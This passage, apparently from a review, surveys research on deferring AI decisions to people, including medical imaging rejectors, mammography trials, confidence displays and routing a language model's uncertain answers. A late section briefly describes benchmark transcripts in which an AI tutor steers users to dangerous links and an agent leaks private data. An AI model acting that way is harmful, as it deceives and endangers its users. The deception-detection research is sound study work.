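| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

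On Collab-CXR, ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone. Deferral with guidance passed 38.2% of the questions to a radiologist and made about a third as many errors as the best single option.

The best rejector was a small neural network trained to predict whether each option would give the right answer. Rejectors built from decision trees did almost as well. A rejector trained with a deferral loss of a kind that theorists have proved consistent reached 94.4% at best, and about 92% when it also received image features. Consistency proofs assume unlimited data, so they guarantee little with 324 images.

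### A rule for conditions instead of images

The simple network scored 97.5% when its only input was the name of the condition. For a given condition, a rejector with that input must treat every X-ray the same way, so it can learn only a list of 14 choices, such as asking a radiologist with AI guidance about fractures.

A list like this can work well when the AI and the radiologist are strong on different conditions. Suppose the AI is right on 98% of questions about one condition and 86% about another, and the radiologist's figures are the reverse. Each is right 92% of the time overall, but giving each question to whichever is better on that condition raises accuracy to 98%. This works even if the rejector can't identify difficult images and the AI's confidence isn't calibrated.

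Information about the individual image did not improve on the best result, which was 97.5% accuracy using only the name of the condition. Adding the AI's output, the closest thing here to a confidence score, left accuracy unchanged, and using that output alone gave 96.8%. General image features lowered accuracy to 94.4%. This is weak evidence against image-level confidence, because 324 images contain few examples of any particular kind of mistake. Still, the improvement on Collab-CXR is not evidence that a rejector can tell which X-rays the AI will misread.

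It also changes what the 38.2% means for workload. If the rejector uses only the condition, it defers the same conditions on every image, so a radiologist would still have to open every X-ray but would answer fewer questions about each one.

The failure of ordinary deferral is harder to explain. The AI was clearly more accurate than the unaided radiologist on some conditions, including fractures. Since their overall accuracies were almost equal, the radiologist must have been more accurate on others. Choosing the better of the two for each condition should therefore have been more accurate than using either alone. Sun and colleagues suggest that the rejector overfitted the small dataset. The rejector may also have chosen the AI almost every time, since its accuracy matched the AI's.

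### Pooled radiologists and simulated guidance

Different combinations of radiologists read different images, which left too little data to train a rejector for each radiologist. Sun and colleagues therefore pooled the readings made without AI help into one artificial expert and those made with AI help into another. The average of several opinions is often more accurate than a typical individual opinion, so a hospital that defers to whichever radiologist is on duty may get less accurate readings than the pooled expert gave.

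Pooling also hides differences in how radiologists use AI assistance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of the same 324 cases, examines how the effect of this assistance varies between radiologists. A rejector trained on the pooled expert can't learn that assistance helps one radiologist and distracts another.

CheXpert and VinDr-CXR include real radiologists' readings, but none made with AI assistance. Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the guided radiologist by flipping some of the correct answers, with a different error rate for each condition. This builds in the pattern that a condition-based rejector exploits, so the results can show that the method finds such a pattern, but not that the pattern occurs in hospitals.

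The simulation also limits how much guidance can help. To match Collab-CXR, the researchers placed the guided radiologist's accuracy between the AI's and the unaided radiologist's on all but 7–14% of conditions, so guidance could be the best option on only one or two of the 14. If Collab-CXR follows this pattern, a list that chose only between the AI and the unaided radiologist should have captured most of the improvement. The gap between 92.0% and 97.5% may therefore be due more to a failure in training ordinary deferral than to the value of guidance.

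### CoDoC: using a finished model's score and past readings

A hospital often can't retrain a commercial AI or see how it works. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) designed a rejector called CoDoC for this situation in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' reading, and whether the patient had the disease.

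CoDoC compares the AI's past performance with the clinicians' at each score, using sensitivity (the share of diseased patients identified) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). The designer decides how much weight to give each measure.

Suppose the past cases include 100 women with breast cancer and 9,900 without. The AI gives scores near 0.4 to 10 of the women with cancer and 90 of those without, and recalls all 100 of these women for further tests. The clinicians recalled 8 of the 10 and cleared 80 of the 90. Deferring to the clinicians at this score would therefore lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity and gain about 0.8 points of specificity. If the designer values a point of each equally, the AI should decide, but if a point of specificity counts three times as much as a point of sensitivity, CoDoC should defer.

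CoDoC needs the score to separate cases where clinicians do better from cases where the AI does better. Like the thresholds in Learn then Test, its rule doesn't treat the score as a probability. Deferral can begin anywhere on the scale.

When the past cases include few cancers, many cut-offs fit them equally well. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing the data across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets, but it improved results on new cases in a US dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

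### CoDoC's results in mammography and tuberculosis screening

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this full process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and sensitivity stayed about the same. The average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

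With another setting, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0% and specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. The researchers counted this specificity as no worse because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. But the drop means 49 false alarms instead of 39 for every 1,000 healthy women.

On a New York dataset, using a different AI, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer readings. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points.

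The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and five commercial AI systems. The task was to decide who needed a laboratory test for the disease. Compared with using the AI alone, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. It did not improve on the other two, which were the most accurate.

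To test whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers let CoDoC defer on up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on the AI, so a rule based only on the score could have added almost nothing. A rejector that also used the X-ray might still do better, if radiologists correct the AI on a recognisable kind of image whose scores overlap with those of other images.

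In the English data, the score carried some information about patients. CoDoC never received patients' ages, but it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI was less accurate than the radiologist.

### Earlier tests with real readers

Earlier studies had evaluated learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, although Sun and colleagues describe their work as the first to do so. CoDoC is a clear counterexample, since it used a fixed AI and clinicians' past decisions to learn when to defer. Wilder and colleagues had also used pathologists' answers in 2020. *Who Should Predict?* tested several deferral methods on about 4,000 chest X-rays with real annotations. Its "human" was one annotator chosen at random and the correct answer was the annotators' consensus, which probably overstates the human's accuracy. Collab-CXR adds real readings made both with and without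 AI help.

### What stored readings can show

Researchers can use stored readings to compare the AI's and the radiologist's assessments of the same image. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) use this comparison to measure the effect of deferral on the deferred cases, which is the person's accuracy on them minus the AI's. In one of their chest X-ray tests, the system deferred about 20% of images, and the person was 20.9 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those images. Deferring them raised accuracy across all images by about 4 points compared with using the AI alone.

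The same calculation can show which patients benefit. For men, the largest gain on deferred images was 26.2 points, while the gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped male patients but not female ones. A hospital would have good reason to investigate, although a non-significant result doesn't establish that women didn't benefit.

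Once a deferral system is in use, the hospital may have only the AI's or the radiologist's answer for each image, not both. Palomba and colleagues then compare images just on either side of the deferral cut-off, which should be similar apart from who answered. If radiologists are right on 90% of the images just above it and the AI on 84% of those just below, deferral raises accuracy by about 6 percentage points near the cut-off, but this doesn't show its effect on images further away. Few cases lie close to any cut-off, and most of the estimates from real datasets were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

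These methods assume that deferring one case does not change the answers to others. About 1.6% of the women in the English mammogram data had cancer, and radiologists had read every scan. With CoDoC, they would read about a third as many scans, probably with a higher share of cancers. They might then become quicker to recall women, or tire sooner. The existing readings can't show how radiologists would respond to this change.

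### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can measure the effect of a new arrangement, including how radiologists respond to it. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in southwest Sweden that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

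The score is a rank, not a probability of cancer. The manufacturer set it so that about a tenth of scans would receive each score, but in the trial 7.2% received a 10. Radiologists could see the scores while reading. For scans that scored 8 or above, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas after first looking at the scan themselves.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines the two reports:

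| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the trial's requirement of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it does not establish a reduction.

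The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI detected 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds would show how many of the extra cancers AI had only found earlier.

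The AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. At least one radiologist read each scan, so the AI's coverage as a selective classifier was zero. The radiologists also overruled it often. They were instructed to recall women the AI placed in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Keeping one reader for every scan limits the cut in radiologists' workload to about half, and letting the AI decide some scans alone can cut it further. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation on past mammograms in which the AI alone cleared scans it classed as normal and recalled women whose scans it classed as suspicious. Radiologists read only the scans in between, which cut their workload by 62.6%. The simulation found no meaningful loss of sensitivity, but the Swedish trial can't confirm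 this, because radiologists read its low-risk scans too.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of assigning readers from the effect of showing them advice. The researchers wanted the scores to make radiologists more cautious about high-risk scans and less likely to recall women with low-risk ones. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of the scores, the marks on the images, or both. Separating assignment from advice would require a trial in which some radiologists receive the same mix of scans without seeing the scores or marks. Testing whether the AI can safely decide alone would require a group of women whose low-risk scans no radiologist reads.

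## How people respond to deferral notices and confidence scores

When an AI defers a case to a person, that person may be told about the deferral, shown the AI's best guess, both, or neither. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) varied the notice and the guess separately and found that each changed how accurately people judged the deferred cases.

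### Wildlife photographs with and without a notice

The cases were photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a project that uses motion-triggered cameras to record wildlife. About seven in ten of its images show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. The task was to say whether an image contained an animal. In past records, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. The AI deferred to a person when its score fell between two cut-offs, which happened for about 1% of images.

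Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images, 20 in each of four formats. They chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly half. The table gives the participants' accuracy. Its two rounded figures are calculated from averages in the paper.

| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

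The deferral notice raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the AI's guess was hidden. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, but they did not record how long people took. The design may also have contributed, because nobody told participants that the AI had deferred all 80 images, so the notice made some images look harder than the rest. In a working system, reviewers would receive only deferred images, all with the notice, so the effect might fade.

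Showing people the AI's guess did more harm than good. Without a deferral notice, it raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had right but lowered it by 8.7 points on images the AI had wrong, where they were right only 41.9% of the time, worse than chance. This seems to be because the same images were hard for both people and the AI. Before seeing the guess, about 70% of people agreed with the AI when it was right but only 45% did when it was wrong, so a wrong guess could mislead more people than a right one could help. People also followed the guess more often when they were unsure of their own answer.

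This result depends on the AI being right half the time. With the same gains and losses, showing the guess would break even if the AI were right on 63% of deferred images. Participants had also practised on ten images, and the AI got nine of them right. This may have led them to trust it too much on the harder test images.

### Human accuracy depends on the message

Most rejectors estimate a person's chance of being right from old answers, which people gave without knowing they were part of a team. Suppose people were right on 58.4% of images of some kind in the old answers, and the AI is right on 60%. The rejector leaves these images to the AI. But if a deferral notice would raise the person's accuracy to 61.9%, the rejector should defer the images to the person. If the screen also shows the AI's guess, the person's accuracy is about 59%, and the rejector is right to leave the images to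 the AI.

To avoid such mistakes, the designer can collect reviewers' answers through the interface they will use. The designer can also treat each kind of message as a separate choice, as in the chest X-ray system that chose between radiologists with and without AI guidance.

The effect on the whole system may be small. If the AI defers 1% of images, a 3.5-point gain on those images adds only 0.035 points overall. The gain would matter much more in a system that defers a third of its cases. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern on every dataset. Two wildlife experts who took the test also did better with the notice, but their results differed in other respects.

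An AI that abstains on some cases can change how people treat its advice on later ones. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people eight personal finance decisions and analysed the answers of 455 of them. One group got advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, then saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, each participant in both groups received a sound recommendation that differed from their own first choice.

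Abstention raised acceptance of this later advice from 38.2% to 53.3% among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to a lighter mental burden, since self-rated experts had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinion. But the comparison group also received two recommendations that could contradict a good first choice, which may have made the self-rated experts less willing to accept the later advice. Accepting advice didn't always improve the decision, because every question had two good options and someone who had already picked one gained nothing by switching to the other.

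### When a calibrated score misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibration can be insufficient for a confidence score that a person sees before making a decision, when that person also has their own opinion.

Imagine a doctor who examines patients and an AI that sees only their scans. An old scar can look like disease on the scan and can also cause symptoms that worry the doctor. The table shows how many of 220 patients are ill:

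| Doctor's own suspicion | AI score 0.30 | AI score 0.60 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 100 (10%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| High | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All | 42 of 140 (30%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 90 of 220 (41%) |

The AI's score is perfectly calibrated, and patients are more likely to be ill when the doctor suspects illness. But when the doctor is already suspicious, the higher score lowers the chance of illness from 80% to 40%, because a scar often causes both the doctor's suspicion and the high score.

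The best rule is to diagnose illness when exactly one of them is alarmed, which is right for 178 patients (81%). A doctor who takes a higher score as stronger evidence of illness will never find this rule. That doctor's best rule is to diagnose illness when at least one of them is alarmed, which is right for 170 patients (77%).

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision rule monotone if greater confidence, from either the person or the AI, never turns a "yes" into a "no". They argue that rational people use monotone rules. They also prove that there are infinitely many situations like the one in the table, where the score is calibrated and "yes" is, on average, more likely to be right when the person is more confident, yet every monotone rule performs worse than the best possible rule. This can happen even if the score is the true probability given all the AI's inputs, because the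 person's confidence may reflect information that the AI lacks. The same kind of hidden information can make a rejector fail.

### Alignment with the person's own confidence

Their remedy is a property they call human-alignment. Write g for the person's confidence that the answer is "yes" before seeing the AI's score, and s for that score. The score is α-aligned if, whenever g′ is at least g and s′ is at least s,

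P(yes | g, s) − P(yes | g′, s′) ≤ α

When both confidences rise or stay the same, the true chance of "yes" can fall by at most α. The full definition also allows leaving out a small share of cases at each level of g. In the doctor's table, α is 0.40, the drop from 80% to 40%.

By the main theorem, if a score is α-aligned, some monotone rule performs within a fixed multiple of α of the best possible rule. If a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, that multiple is 2.5. A person using the best monotone rule therefore loses at most five percentage points of accuracy when α is 0.02, and nothing when α is zero. This bound can be very loose. For the doctor's table, it is 100 points, while the actual loss is about four.

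Multicalibration is one way to achieve alignment. Here the subgroups are the levels of the person's own confidence. If the score is accurate to within α/2 at every level, then

P(yes | g, s) ≤ s + α/2 ≤ s′ + α/2 ≤ P(yes | g′, s′) + α

and the score is α-aligned. In the example, the AI would replace its two scores with different ones for each level of suspicion. An unsuspicious doctor would see 0.10 or 0.80, and a suspicious one would see 0.80 where the old score was 0.30 and 0.40 where it was 0.60. Diagnosing illness whenever the score is above 0.5 is a monotone rule, and it gets all 178 patients right.

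This requires the doctor to state a level of suspicion before seeing the score, and it requires enough past cases at each level. It also leaves the doctor with less to do afterwards, because software could apply the 0.5 threshold to a score that already accounts for the doctor's suspicion and reach the same decisions.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for these reversals in existing data from four tasks, in which 471 people answered questions before and after seeing advice. People with advice did better than the advice alone in only one task, identifying cities from photographs, which had the fewest reversals. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways.

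### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment with 703 people for *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. Each AI probability was used with two piles, one with a share of red cards above that probability and one with a share below it by the same amount, so the AI was calibrated by design.

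The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards players saw. In one group, they biased the selection so that the redder of the two piles showed fewer red cards than it should. Players therefore tended to be less confident in red when red was more likely. A second group had the opposite bias and a third had none. A fourth group had the same bias as the first, but saw AI probabilities that had been multicalibrated to players' stated confidence, using data from the games of 302 other players.

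| Cards shown | Largest reversal | AI's calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's probability | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Same bias, AI multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Biased away from the AI's probability | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |

Among the three uncorrected groups, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest calibration error, so good calibration does not ensure good alignment.

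Players whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess in the two better-aligned groups. But the players in these groups had seen different selections of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. The theorem can't explain a gap that large, because it limits only what a monotone rule can achieve, and the best monotone rule was almost equally accurate in every group. The researchers point out that players and the AI disagreed in more rounds when alignment was better, which gave players more chances to correct a bad guess. In some of those rounds, though, the AI led players to abandon a good guess.

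The fairer test compares the first group with the fourth, because only the AI's probabilities differed between them. Multicalibration raised the share of best final guesses by about two percentage points after both good and bad first guesses. The evidence was strong for the good first guesses and weak for the bad ones, so multicalibration probably helped, but not by much. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer bins or more data.

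### Making advice look more certain

Displaying an AI's confidence score can serve three goals: improving the user's current decision, helping the user judge when to rely on the AI, or teaching the user to judge better without it. Studies of displayed confidence seem to contradict one another partly because they measure progress toward different goals.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) pursued the first goal. Their participants judged the period of paintings, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level. Each answered a question, saw advice, and could then revise the answer. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

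In the first round of data, people changed their response after receiving advice only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small model to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much, then used it to choose a better way to display confidence. Their display takes the log-odds of the favoured answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies them by one fitted number and adds another. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 0.5, so if the added number is 1, even a barely favoured answer appears with a confidence of 73%. The change affected people but would not affect a selective classifier, because the favoured answer and the order of the cases stay the same.

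On nearly all of the four tasks, Americans who saw the exaggerated advice improved more than those who saw the original. Two further tests in the UK, with 50 people each, showed gains of 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities.

Exaggerating the advice's confidence helped because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. On paintings, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice 90%. If their errors were unrelated, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so getting people to follow it more often would help. Under the same assumption, if an expert were right 90% of the time and the advice 80%, the advice would be right in only 31% of disagreements, and the same exaggeration would do harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts. They acknowledge that the display can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

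### Misleading scores and reliance

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite effect. Their 126 participants identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The calibrated version raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. People followed wrong advice more often with the overconfident AI (41% against 28%) and rejected correct advice more often with the underconfident one (83% against 73%).

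This study may conflict with the earlier one because its advice was right only 70% of the time, compared with 78% to 90% in the earlier study. The two studies also distorted the confidence scores differently. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their distortion to observed behaviour, whereas this study tested scores that were too high or too low.

Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants about any miscalibration and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results didn't improve.

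People can learn to correct a distorted score if they get enough feedback. In Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched moving dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and judged whether the AI was right. Both colours had the same number of dots, so only the AI's stated confidence could help. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time in every group:

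| AI's stated confidence | Best cut-off for trusting it | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 0.75 | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 0.25 | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 0.50, trust below it | 42% | 69% |

People almost completely corrected for confidence scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores, where low confidence meant the AI was probably right, were much harder to correct for. Among participants who saw reversed scores, 44% failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

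Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. A person multiplies the AI's stated log-odds by a sensitivity and adds a baseline level of trust to get perceived log-odds, then adjusts the sensitivity and baseline after each surprise. In the group with inflated scores, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9. In the reversed group, sensitivity became negative for those who learned and ended near zero for the others, which means the others had come to ignore the score.

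The task was easier than most real ones. The scores for the two kinds of answer differed so much that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Even the "standard" scores were far from calibrated, since the distributions that generated them imply that answers with a stated confidence of 70% were right more than 99% of the time. Participants therefore had to find a cut-off rather than learn what each probability meant. They also received immediate feedback, which doctors often don't get. In the first city experiment, which gave no feedback, most people took distorted scores at face value.

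### What people keep after the AI has gone

Seeing an AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

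While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved towards 80.4%, and some of the change remained after the AI was gone. Their accuracy did not change, so someone who was right 64% of the time and already 70% confident would become more overconfident by copying a well-calibrated AI's confidence. When participants got feedback on every answer, the shift was smaller and no longer clearly present in the final stage.

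If a person's confidence follows the AI's, it is a weaker sign of which of them is more likely to be right. This is a problem for any team that lets its more confident member decide.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) used this tendency to help people. 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, a type of immature cell. Too many blasts can be a sign of cancer. The novices first judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each one. For the next 100 cells, they saw an AI's prediction instead. Finally, they judged another set without the AI or any feedback.

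Each participant saw predictions from the same neural network, which was right about 94% of the time, in one of three displays. The first showed the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it was trained on people's probability judgments. The second showed probabilities recalibrated to match the network's accuracy, so they were close to 0 or 1 for most cells. The third showed only "blast" or "non-blast".

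The study measured calibration error as the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, which gives smaller numbers than ECE. The table compares judgments before and after people saw the AI:

| Display | AI's calibration error | People's error before | People's error after | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 points |
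| Recalibrated | 0.005 | 0.062 | about the same | 3.0 points |
| Labels only | not applicable | 0.067 | about the same | 2.6 points |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. The typical gap between the probability people stated and the actual frequency fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. Accuracy gains were too similar across the displays to credit any one of them.

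Novices were far too confident at first. According to the study's fitted averages, when someone in the cautious group gave a cell a 95% chance of being a blast, the actual chance was about 73%. After practice with the cautious display, the actual chance rose to about 83%. The recalibrated display could not correct this overconfidence, because near-certainty was appropriate for a network with 94% accuracy but not for a novice with 70%.

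People learned to be less certain in general but did not learn which cells were hard. In an exploratory analysis that corrected for each person's overall tendency towards certainty, their judgments separated the two kinds of cell only slightly better, and the improvement was no larger in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw labels. A short instruction to be less certain might have had the same effect, but the study did not include one. The study also took place in a single session, so the benefit may not last.

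### Honest scores and adjusted scores

The case for adjusting a confidence score is that many people ignore good advice or copy a level of confidence that doesn't suit them, and calibration prevents neither. But Vodrahalli and colleagues made scores more extreme to improve immediate decisions, while the blood-cell study found that less extreme scores led to better judgment later, so a hospital that wanted both from a trainee could not get them from one adjusted score.

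Whether an adjustment helps also depends on the person. Exaggeration helps people who are less accurate than the AI but hurts those who are more accurate. Understatement helps an overconfident novice but could make a cautious one worse. Either adjustment may stop working once people learn to correct for it, as they did with the dots.

A calibrated probability can serve many people and purposes. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk and one who would wait until 30% can both use the same number, and so can a rejector that compares the AI with each of them. A calibrated probability is also easier to check. If an auditor found that a network with 94% accuracy reported much lower confidence, they would see the same warning sign as in the lender's altered model, and would have to find out whether the purpose was to teach or to conceal.

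The human-aligned approach avoids part of this conflict because a multicalibrated score is still a calibrated probability, so no one has to misstate the AI's estimate. The score changes with the person's confidence because that confidence is evidence about the case. The approach had a small benefit in the card game.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping calibrated probabilities separate from scores altered for teaching. The calibrated probability should remain available, and any altered score should be labelled. The study did not test whether a cautious display still teaches people who know that it understates the AI's accuracy.

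## Routing a language model's least confident answers to people

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so its rejector has to work on tasks as different as checking facts and spotting deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a confidence score is enough to do this. They gave 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to 420 people recruited online. The questions covered expert knowledge, web searches, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers dropped one dataset because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of it right, leaving people almost nothing to correct. They used the other 1,586 questions.

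### From 20 answers to one score

GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated a confidence between 0 and 1 each time. The most common answer became its final answer, and that answer's score was the average confidence of the responses that gave it. If 14 responses name one politician with an average confidence of 0.85 and six name another, the score is 0.85, regardless of the confidence stated in the other six. Using the share of matching responses as the score would give 0.70. Xu and colleagues tried both scores and kept the average stated confidence, which had the lower Brier score after recalibration.

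They fitted an isotonic regression to 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it lowered the ECE from 0.182 to 0.077. For the human answer, they took the majority vote of three people and recalibrated those people's confidence in the same way. They then compared three rules for choosing who answers:

- The person answers if the model's confidence is below a cut-off.
- The person answers if the model's confidence is below one cut-off and the person's is above another.
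- The person answers if the model's confidence is below a cut-off and no higher than the person's.

Under all three rules, people need to answer only the questions where the model's confidence is below the cut-off. Under the second and third rules, the model's answer may then replace the person's.

### A gain of four questions

On the 952 test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, people 49.9%, and the best team 69.3%. The team got four more questions right than the model, three of them from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that call for a web search. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small. A test at the usual 5% level would find a difference 5% of the time even if there were none, so the results don't show whether the team had a small benefit or no benefit.

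People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rejector would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The confidence score identified very few of those questions, and the rules left at least 93% of all questions with the model.

The questions on which the model was least confident were often hard for people too. Xu and colleagues found that on the 122 such questions in the test data, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%, so handing them all to people would have slightly lowered the team's accuracy. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the model or the majority had it would have raised accuracy on these questions to 53.3%. Identifying the model's likely mistakes therefore wasn't enough to show where people would do better.

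### Calibrated scores that could not rank

On the deception sets, the score didn't even separate the model's mistakes from its correct answers. The task was to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious in each of the sets' 306 transcripts. In Hidden Agenda, for example, a friendly tutor may be trying to get the user to click a dangerous link. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent may be leaking private information while doing ordinary office work.

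GPT-5-mini was right on 76.8% of the transcripts. One of its confidence scores measured how often its repeated answers agreed. Platt scaling cut this score's ECE from 0.255 to 0.052 but left its AUROC at 0.514, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 39 raw and recalibrated scores had a much higher AUROC.

The recalibrated score conveyed little more than the model's average accuracy. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.768 would produce a Brier score of 0.768 × 0.232 = 0.178, compared with 0.181 for the recalibrated score. Like the 0.70 on every envelope, such a score can't show which transcripts a person should read.

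Pooling the three deception sets may have made the ranking look worse than it is within each one. The model was highly confident on SHADE-Arena but right only 59.4% of the time, which would put many wrong answers among the most confident ones in the combined list. A chart of SHADE-Arena alone shows accuracy rising with confidence.

People and the model made different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation that the model missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links that people missed. A rejector that identified the type of threat might therefore work where confidence failed, although Xu and colleagues had few examples of each type.

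### Showing people the model's suggestions

Another group of participants answered the questions the model was least confident about after seeing its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, which is one more correct answer than the model gave.

Most of the improvement was on questions that the model got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. A team gains nothing when a person adopts an answer that the model would have given anyway. On questions that the model got wrong, people's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Participants adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time on these questions.

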